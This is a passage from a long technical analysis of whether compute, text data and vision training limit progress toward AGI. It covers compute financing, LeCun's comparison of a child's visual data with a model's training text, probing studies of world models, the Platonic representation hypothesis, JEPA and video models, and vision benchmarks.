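Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet demand. Investment across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending would, it would reach $16 trillion in two years, roughly half of what the United States economy produces annually. The industry as a whole therefore cannot grow that fast for long.

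Individual companies have had little trouble borrowing so far. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced $50 billion of new infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. About $35 billion of that debt pays for TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

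Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The unprotected loan is good evidence for this, because those investors were betting on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But most of the debt relies on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more chips. If demand for AI fell, both companies would lose sales while having to pay out on the guarantees, and would probably be less willing to back the next project.

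#### Electricity, chips and memory

Sites with a large power connection and the necessary permits are harder to find than funding. Anthropic's buildout uses five data centres of 168 to 430 megawatts each, mostly from different developers who already controlled such sites. Spreading out adds capacity quickly, but a training run that uses several sites has to keep passing data between them.

Chip production has been rising fast. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is more than OpenAI's whole stock, which Epoch AI estimated at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. But access is uneven. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

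Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can produce tokens. The combined bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to an Epoch AI chart in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, much faster than the capacity for raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips of late 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model, depending on how much text each request contains. At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough to run 10 million to 400 million copies at once. If AGI needed no more compute to run than such a model, a shortage of chips would not prevent its wide use.

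Training is likely to meet physical limits sooner. Estimates from early 2025 suggest that electricity becomes a serious obstacle at about 10²⁹ FLOP for a single run, that chip production and data limit runs to about 10³⁰, and that delays within data centres limit them to about 10³¹. If training compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the largest run would reach the first of these levels, 200 times the size of Grok 4's, around the end of 2029. The 9.7-year calculation assumes that growth continues well beyond that. If the ten orders of magnitude are counted from Grok 4, physical compute has to supply more than five of them, which means a run of about 10³² FLOP. Unless the estimated limits are far too low, better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

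#### Whether training runs are still growing

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run grew about 25-fold, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Since then the trend has been less clear. According to the 2026 newsletter on algorithmic progress, AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

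A lack of chips does not fully explain this. If OpenAI had used all of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for one run of a hundred days, at 30% of their top speed, it would have performed

1.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

about nine times as much as Grok 4's training took. But a company also needs its chips for experiments and for paying customers, and while customers want more computing power than anyone can supply, a larger training run means giving up revenue. Companies may go back to larger runs when chips are more plentiful or when they expect a bigger improvement from them. Until they do, a forecast that assumes 3.6 times more physical compute every year is probably too early, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, its figure for algorithms is too high as well.

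## How much of the world can be learned from text

More computing power helps only if the training data contains what the system has to learn, and language models learn mostly from text. LeCun argues that text contains too little, partly by comparing the number of bytes in a model's training text with the number that reach a small child through the eyes.

### What a child sees in four years

The data scientist Tho Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the assumptions behind an early version of LeCun's comparison. A child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, or about 11 hours a day. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

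16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. The child has received nearly 60 times as much data, which LeCun rounds to 50.

The data rate per fibre is the weakest assumption. In a newer version of the comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts the child's visual data and the model's training text at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. If the waking hours and number of fibres are unchanged, each fibre carries about one byte a second. Other estimates of the optic nerves' output range from 1 to 10 million bits a second, or 7 × 10¹² to 7 × 10¹³ bytes over four years, which is less than LeCun's newer figure for the text. The comparison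 therefore can't establish that a child gets more data than a language model.

Words make up very little of a child's data. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or 48 million by the age of four. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens gets about 7.5 trillion words, over 150,000 times as many. Either the senses make up for much of the missing text, or children learn better from words than the model does, or both.

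Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because much of what the eyes deliver is repetition. Once a model has learned that walls stay where they are, another million frames of wall add nothing. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but he replies that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting one part of the data from another, needs redundancy. If nothing in a video frame followed from the rest, a model would indeed have nothing to learn by predicting it. This is a reason to train on video, but it doesn't make the number of bytes a good measure of what a model can learn from it.

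Text, by contrast, is already condensed. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" is 24 bytes long and covers more cases of falling than any child has seen. A reader who has seen things fall learns a great deal from it, but a model that has only read about falling may learn much less. The two sides disagree about how much less.

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed how fast people process information in tasks such as typing and memorising, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second. Over 16,000 hours that makes only 72 megabytes, far less than LeCun's figure. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain implants, points out that the rate covers only information that changes the outcome of the task. In typing, that includes the choice of key but not how hard the finger presses. A child can learn how a full cup behaves from signals that never affect a choice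 of this kind, so the 72 megabytes are not an estimate of how much information the child learns from. They do suggest that skilled behaviour uses a tiny part of what the senses deliver, and that a mind may not need all the bytes it receives.

### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth are a better test than any count of bytes, because they receive none of the visual data that LeCun counts. A commenter on the blog post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison between children and models should include blind and deafblind people and count the pictures that current models train on.

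Blind people talk much as sighted people do. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on whether thought depends on the body, reports that blind people's knowledge of concepts closely resembles that of sighted people, even for objects and events that most people learn about by sight. Some evidence suggests that blind people understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do, possibly because the part of the brain that usually handles vision responds to language instead, or because they rely more on the wording since they have no visual cues.

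Colour is the hardest case for learning without sight, since no other sense detects it, but people blind from birth often learn through language to associate colours with things consistently. Earlier research summarised in *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* found that blind and sighted people share more of their understanding of colour for natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than for manufactured objects whose colour has no function. This pattern fits knowledge gained from conversation and reasoning. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can work out why it should be easy to notice, but nothing about a mug implies that it is blue, and people seldom mention it. A language model should have the same gap, because it also learns about colour through language.

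The clearest evidence of what blind people lack comes from those who gain sight. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them at first sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes a modern test with five children aged 8 to 17 who had had little or no sight before treatment. They could tell objects apart by eye but could not match what they saw with what they had felt, so knowing a shape by touch was not enough to recognise it by sight. Richard Held and colleagues, who published the test in 2011, added that the children quickly learned to make the match.

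These findings also bear on a long dispute about what happens in the brain when people understand words. Reading about actions activates areas that control movement, and reading about colours activates visual areas. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* cites three views of this activity: that it is necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither. Blind people's knowledge counts against the view that such visual activity is necessary.

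Blind people learn about the world without sight, but they still touch, hear and move. Handling a cup teaches them a lot about it that has nothing to do with how it looks. Even a deafblind person who learns language through touch learns it from another person while acting in the world. The human evidence therefore counts against treating vision as a requirement for general intelligence, but it does not show that text is enough, because no human being has ever learned from text alone.

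### Board games, place names and taxi routes

Researchers can look inside neural networks trained only on sequences of symbols. They train a probe, a small program, to predict some fact about the world, such as the position of a game piece, from a network's internal state.

This line of research began with the Othello experiment described earlier, in which researchers read the position of the pieces from a network that had seen only moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because it has simple rules but far too many possible games for a network to memorise. When they altered the network's internal state as if one piece had changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts. So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

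Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a very simple probe could recover the state of the Othello board from a model's internal features once they labelled pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In the newest replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

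In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied the same approach to models trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models tens of thousands of place names and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes put most places not used to train them roughly where they belong on a map, and similar probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when artworks appeared. This shows that text conveys a good deal of geography. The result is modest, however, because writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, and a probe's success in reading a coordinate does not prove that the model uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 that found world representations in language models on other spatial tasks.

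Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict well even when its internal map is wrong. They trained networks on taxi routes through a graph of Manhattan's streets with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose legal turns, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

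Choosing legal turns is weak evidence that a network has a map of the streets. In Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the position and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same onward turns after both. They also forced the networks to take detours.

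| Training routes | Score on the same-corner test | Valid routes after detours at 10% of turns | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variations | 5% | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 50% | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues then pieced together a street map from the routes that the wandering network produced. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the true map.

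Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same network and concluded instead that it contained an accurate map, in which they could identify nearly every intersection and recover 89% of the street connections they tested. When they changed its internal state so that the taxi seemed to be at another corner, the network produced the right turn for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% after a change to a random corner. Its errors occurred because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns and sometimes mixes up two corners on long journeys, when the taxi is far from the destination. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of legal journeys from 91.5% to 97.3%.

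The original criticism still holds for the networks that learned from realistic routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably find representations of fewer than a fifth of the intersections in them. The share depends on how strictly one measures, since a probe by Vafa and colleagues had located the taxi over 90% of the time in every network. But the networks trained on realistic routes failed after a few detours, so whatever they had learned was not much use off the usual routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random legal games kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once.

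The purpose behind the data may therefore matter as much as its quantity. A driver who always takes the shortest route never shows what happens after a wrong turn, and championship players avoid silly positions. Human writing is also purposeful, since people mostly record what they think is worth telling. Quantity could explain part of the difference, since the network trained on wandering routes had 4.7 billion tokens and the one trained on varied shortest routes had 1.7 billion. But a threefold difference in data is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

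The learning method also made some difference. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks that learned from wandering. Training a network to also predict its own next internal state raised the share of recoverable street connections from 82% to 95%. This gives some support to LeCun's preference for predicting representations, though next-token prediction alone had already produced most of the map.

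### Which parts of a concept come through

Maps and game boards follow exact rules, but most of what people know about a rose or a hammer does not. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and thousands of people rated about 4,400 words for such everyday concepts. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

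The models agreed most with people on features that do not involve the senses or movement, such as emotional tone, less on sensory features, and least on features that involve moving the body. This is roughly what one would expect if text conveys what people discuss but not what they feel while doing things. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision, which suggests that pictures supply some of what text lacks. Those models were also newer, so image training may not be the only cause, but a general improvement would not obviously favour vision.

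Ratings are an indirect measure, though. A model could misjudge how much people use their feet when they dance and still answer practical questions about dancing correctly. Also, most of the raters could see. If people blind from birth rated the same words differently for vision, nobody would conclude that they lacked the concepts.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models grow, those trained on text and those trained on images come to represent the world in much the same way, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. If this is right, a system could learn from text much of what it would learn from images.

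To measure how well vision and language models agree, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. If a picture and its caption shared two neighbours out of ten, the score would be 0.2. Chance alone gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although neither had trained on the other's kind of data. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that such agreement has a limit because the senses pick up different things. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

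The scores are low in absolute terms, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) argues that even these overstate the agreement. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at that size. The agreement did not fall when the researchers counted a fixed share of the collection as neighbours instead of ten. They concluded that text and images share broad categories but not fine detail. For a photograph of a car, for instance, a vision model may find another car seen from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

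They also tested whether short captions were to blame by generating descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose at first but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By one measure of how the models ordered all the pictures by similarity, it reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. This suggests that short captions do not fully explain the remaining difference. But it does not prove that the language model lacks the information, because two models can hold the same information and organize it differently.

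Other tests give mixed results. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise as models get larger, even if the models' representations have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence that whole representations converge disappeared, but the models still placed the same items close together. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allowed for several captions per image and several images per caption, and found that vision and language models share distinctions fine enough to match human judgements. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how strong a form of similarity each one tests for. Sharing neighbours is one of the weakest forms, while the original hypothesis requires one of the strongest.

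The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models may also depend on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they get better at reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found the same weak trend with noisy captions, but a clearer one with careful descriptions written by people. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with vision models and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement reached just over 0.3 on this easier, small-scale test, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

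LeCun also expects representations to converge, but he favours a kind of system called a JEPA over language models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, separately trained systems will learn the same representation apart from a rotation, like two maps of a city that differ only in which way up they are. Each system has to learn from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. A JEPA can do this by learning to represent both captions alike, which keeps what they have in common and ignores the wording. Next-token prediction instead pairs the beginning of a passage with its continuation, and these share the writer's style as well as the subject.

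In their experiments, a JEPA with 109 million parameters trained only on text scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times its size, scored 0.154. On the same collection of captions, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer examples than next-token prediction to reach a given level of agreement. If these results hold up, some apparent limits of text are limits of the training method. But someone has to know which captions describe the same photograph, so the photographs still contribute information. The proof also assumes that each observation fully determines the scene, which a caption does not. Both authors work at LeCun's company, AMI Labs.

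Even complete agreement between models would not settle whether they represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models may resemble one another because they have picked up the same accidental correlations. For AGI, it matters more whether a model trained on both text and images can do anything that a model trained only on text cannot.

### Whether pictures help with text

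If text leaves out something that reasoning needs, training on pictures should improve a model's answers to purely written questions. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by OpenAI that it does. But the gain was small on the exams for which OpenAI published GPT-4's results. The versions with and without vision got the same score on the American bar exam, and they scored 163 and 161 respectively on the law school entrance test. Some of the other exams included pictures, which gave the version with vision an advantage unrelated to reasoning about text.

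A newer comparison of this kind is hard to make because developers now routinely train their leading models on images and seldom publish results for an otherwise identical text-only model. Herbst and colleagues offer indirect evidence: language models that agreed more with vision models also did better on tests of general and scientific knowledge, but not significantly better on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Huh and colleagues had found a link with GSM8K in 2024, but it did not hold for the newer set of models. Neither correlation shows how adding images to a model's training would affect its performance. They fit the idea that vision matters more for knowledge of things than for abstract reasoning, which would make it less of a bottleneck for mathematics or law than for advice on fixing a leaking tap.

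### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could settle much of this question by training three models that differ only in their data. One would learn from text, another from the same text plus video, and a control from the same text plus enough extra text to match the computation used for the video. All three would answer written questions about what happens when someone tips, bends or stacks newly built objects. The researchers would have to keep what happened to the objects private until after the test, so that no model could have read about it.

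The trend across several model sizes would matter more than any single score. If the advantage of video shrank as the models grew, text would contain the information and video would only be a quicker way to get it. If the advantage persisted despite the extra text, training on text alone would be holding the models back. People blind from birth should answer the same questions after handling similar objects. Wherever they did as well as sighted people and the text-only model did not, a lack of sight could not explain the model's lower score. A lack of touch or action, or the way the model learns, would be a more likely explanation.

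The taxi experiments suggest a cheaper test that needs no video. Researchers could add to the training text dull, exhaustive accounts of people handling ordinary objects for no purpose, including the mistakes that nobody normally writes down. If a text-only model then stopped making physical errors on new objects, the obstacle would have been what people choose to write about, and developers could remove that obstacle without giving the model senses.

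## How machines learn to see and to predict what happens next

Developers usually give a language model vision by turning images into tokens. Some instead train a model to generate the next frames of a video, while LeCun wants models to predict an abstract representation of what comes next. These methods differ in what they lead a model to learn, how much computation they take, and where they fail.

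### Turning pictures into tokens

Suppose a picture is 256 pixels wide and 256 high. Software cuts it into a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. An image encoder network processes all the patches together and produces a new list of numbers for each one, describing what the patch shows and how it fits into the picture. A small connecting network converts these lists to the length the language model uses for words. The language model receives the 256 converted lists as picture tokens, along with the tokens of a question, and predicts the answer one token at a time.

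Developers usually train the encoder first, on captioned pictures. Training moves the code for each picture closer to the code for its own caption and away from the codes for other captions. Two leading encoders of this type, SigLIP2 and the Perception Encoder, have 1.2 and 1.9 billion parameters, which is small for a modern AI model. Developers then train the connecting network, and often the language model too, on pictures with questions and answers.

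Training an encoder on captions does little to make it retain visual details that the captions omit. For example, "A dog on a beach" is a good caption whichever way the dog is looking. Other text descriptions can omit such details too. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of basic vision, cites earlier research in which multimodal models failed to distinguish pictures that plainly looked different.

An encoder can also learn to see without captions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on video without any text, then connected it to a language model that put the answers into words. The combined system correctly answered 84% of the questions about videos in PerceptionTest, the best result at the time for a language model with about 8 billion parameters.

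### Generating the next frame

A video generator learns by trying to reproduce filmed frames. Many current generators first compress each frame into a shorter code. To make a new frame, the model starts with a code of random noise and removes the noise in several steps, guided by the earlier frames. A decoder then turns the finished code into pixels. If the model also receives actions, such as key presses, it can learn how they change the scene and become a world model that a person or program can control.

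Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that a user can move through them in real time, at 24 frames a second and a resolution of 720p, and that they stay consistent for a few minutes. The worlds of its predecessor, Genie 2, stayed consistent for about one minute. Genie 3 makes each frame in turn and looks back over up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* explains that if the user returns to a place after a minute, or 1,440 frames, the model has to refer back to what it showed there.

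According to R&D World, Google lists several limits: the user can perform only a narrow range of actions, sessions last only minutes, and the physics is rudimentary when several characters interact. A convincing picture is also weak evidence that a model predicts correctly, because a viewer rarely knows what should have happened next.

Dreamer 4 passed a stricter test, in which a program had to learn to act from a world model's predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps such as gathering wood and making better and better tools. Its world model trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated). The program that chooses actions first imitated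 the recorded players. It then practised inside the world model, which generated the result of each action, and received rewards for progress. It never played the real game during training, and was the first program to obtain diamonds under that restriction.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn to act from recordings alone, at least in a game where the same action has much the same effect every time. Dreamer 4 needed only a small amount of video with recorded actions to learn what the controls do, and could learn most of the rest from video without recorded actions. That is encouraging for learning from internet video, which hardly ever includes a record of actions. But the world model is far from a full copy of the game. It has a short memory and often gets the player's inventory wrong. Such errors would also matter in a kitchen, where a robot has to remember what it put in the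 cupboard.

### Predicting a code instead of a picture

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts codes, as Dreamer 4 does. Dreamer 4's decoder has to rebuild the picture from its codes, so they must retain details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA has no decoder, so its codes can leave such details out.

V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented large example. Its training repeats these steps:

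1. Software cuts a video clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns each visible block into a code.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these codes and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the codes of the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and produces the codes that the predictor should have found.
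5. The training software adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

With this method, the encoder can give every block the same code, which brings the prediction error to zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It can also be partial, when the codes differ in only a few of the ways they could. Video generators avoid the problem because they must rebuild the pictures, and different pictures can't be rebuilt from identical codes.

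V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by setting the parameters of the encoder's copy to a running average of the encoder's recent parameters. The copy therefore changes slowly, and because the software never adjusts it to reduce the error, training cannot directly make the targets easier to predict. This works in practice, but nobody has proved that training will avoid identical codes, which would still give an error of zero. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call such training brittle because it depends on a delicate balance of settings.

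They propose a penalty that makes identical codes costly:

total error = prediction error + weight × distance of the codes from a bell-shaped distribution

To measure that distance, the software takes the codes for a batch of pictures and finds their positions along many randomly chosen directions. Along each direction, the positions should form a bell curve with a fixed spread. If every picture had the same code, the positions would all coincide and the penalty would be large. Checking single directions is enough because a set of codes has the right shape overall exactly when it has the right shape along every direction. The penalty makes the slowly changing copy unnecessary.

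The method may not behave in practice as the theory predicts. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) finds that the resulting codes do not have the intended distribution, that the penalty can be small even when they are far from it, and that accuracy depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In *LeVJEPA* (2026), Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, including Balestriero and LeCun, applied the method to video and got competitive results with the weight fixed at 0.02 throughout. Their results show that the method can work without adjusting the weight for each experiment, but not how well other values would have worked. Their largest encoder was also about a third the size of V-JEPA 2's.

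Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million samples, made up of over a million hours of video and a million still images. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters. On a test of recognising movements in short clips, it got 77.3% right, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. It did slightly worse than the best image encoders at naming objects in photographs. It was also tested on predicting what people in cooking videos would do one second later. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous best system. Its predictions were less accurate further ahead, and it could choose only from a fixed list of kitchen actions.

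Eleven times as many videos, a model three times as large, longer training and more detailed clips together raised the average score on six recognition tests by only four points, to 88.2%. V-JEPA 2 learned only from its errors on hidden blocks, so its training did not directly reward useful codes for visible blocks. Kuhn and colleagues saw much less separation between an animal and the furniture around it in V-JEPA 2's codes for parts of a picture than in their own system's. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to count errors on both visible and hidden blocks, which gives more detailed codes.

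Predicting codes can also make planning much faster. Assran and colleagues added a predictor of the effects of a robot arm's movements to V-JEPA 2, and compared the system with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 20 million hours of video. On the same chip, Cosmos took four minutes to choose one movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2's predictor has only 300 million parameters, which may explain part of its speed advantage, so the comparison is not a clean test of LeCun's argument against generating pixels.

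### The computing cost of video

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a million hours of video, and uses one frame a second and 256 tokens per frame:

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 1 frame per second × 256 tokens ≈ 9.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter and token, training takes

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (9.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training on the video at one frame a second takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train the same model on 10 trillion tokens of text. But one frame a second is too few to show how a glass slips from a hand. At 24 frames a second, training takes 24 times as much compute, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about twice as much as training on the text. Other choices affect the compute nearly as much as the frame rate does.

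| Change to the example | Effect on the cost of training |
|---|---|
| 24 frames a second instead of one | 24 times higher |
| 20 million hours of video, as for Cosmos | 20 times higher |
| Frames at 720p, with patches of the same size | 14 times higher |
| Discarding 95% of the tokens | 20 times lower |
| 1 billion parameters, as in V-JEPA 2 | 100 times lower |

With the first two changes, training takes about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half the estimate for Grok 4. Adding the third raises it to nearly 4 × 10²⁷, about what OpenAI's whole stock of chips could do in a hundred days by the earlier estimate. So the largest developers have enough computing power to train on a great deal of video, though not yet on all of it in full detail. The calculation also leaves out comparing tokens with one another within a clip, which takes computation that grows with the square of the clip's length. One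 minute at 24 frames a second is almost 370,000 tokens. V-JEPA 2 learned from clips of at most 16 seconds, and Assran and colleagues began with shorter, less detailed clips to save computation. They estimate that training on the longest and sharpest clips throughout would have taken one chip about 60 years, and that their method cut this to about seven.

Much of a video is repetition, so many of its tokens can be discarded with little loss. When Kuhn and colleagues randomly dropped 95% of the tokens, their system's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs rose from 33.9% to 47.6%. Over the same number of training passes, it matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with between a sixth and a twentieth of the computation. The saving is less certain for movement. Dropping more than 30% of the tokens made the system worse at recognising motion, and it needed longer training to recover. With equal computation,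 it still scored 40.4% on motion, against 43.6% for the best rival. The details that matter for physical understanding may therefore be the ones that take the most computation to keep.

They also compared video with still images, using frames from the same videos and the same amount of computation. The system trained on still frames was slightly better than the video system at recognising objects (53.8% against 50.7%) but much worse at recognising movements (16.9% against 30.4%). The two systems also learned in different ways, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but video does seem to supply something that still images lack.

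Watching video is expensive even after training. A model with 100 billion parameters that takes in 24 frames a second, at 256 tokens each, needs

24 × 256 × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This is slightly more than the top speed of one H100 chip, and over a hundred times what the model needs to generate 50 tokens of text a second. A shortage of computing power could therefore limit how many systems can watch the world continuously, even if it does not stop developers from training one.

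### Tests of basic vision

Multimodal models do better on difficult questions about pictures than on some easy ones. *BabyVision* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. But that score is a poor measure of vision, because an earlier model got 42.9% on the same test without seeing the pictures. On BLINK, a test of visual problems that need no special knowledge, people scored 95.7% and leading models scored far lower.

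*BabyVision* compares models with children aged 3 to 12. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with children aged 6 and 7. The children averaged about 95 out of 100, but that average comes from only three children.

The newest evidence is *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,876 questions about pictures and kept only those that three people independently answered correctly. It also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6% under a generous rule that counts an answer as right if any of three attempts is correct.

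| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising written characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

Two models released by the same company in 2026 differ by 28 points, so any particular score soon becomes out of date. Progress is uneven, though. When asked how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, but the right answer was 106. All four models whose answers Su and colleagues examined read the misspelled word "cirto" in a comic as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", a word one would expect in a jagged speech bubble.

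Su and colleagues removed questions that current models found easy, so GPT-6 Astra's error rate of a third applies to hard cases rather than everyday visual questions. Over 70% of the questions involve reading text, shapes or charts. The people who checked the questions could zoom in on the original pictures, while some models received resized versions. The computation needed to process video can't explain the errors, since each question involves a single picture.

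### Judging space from video

VSI-Bench tests whether a model can work out the layout of a room from a video. According to *Spatial Understanding from Videos* (2025), it has over 5,000 questions about 288 indoor videos, including questions on the size of an object, the distance between two things and the route to the door. *InternSpatial* (2025) reports an average score of 32.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 43.8 on object size and 38.2 on room size. A much smaller model gained 10.7 points from training on spatial questions and reached an average of 52.3, which suggests that part of the problem was a lack of suitable training data.

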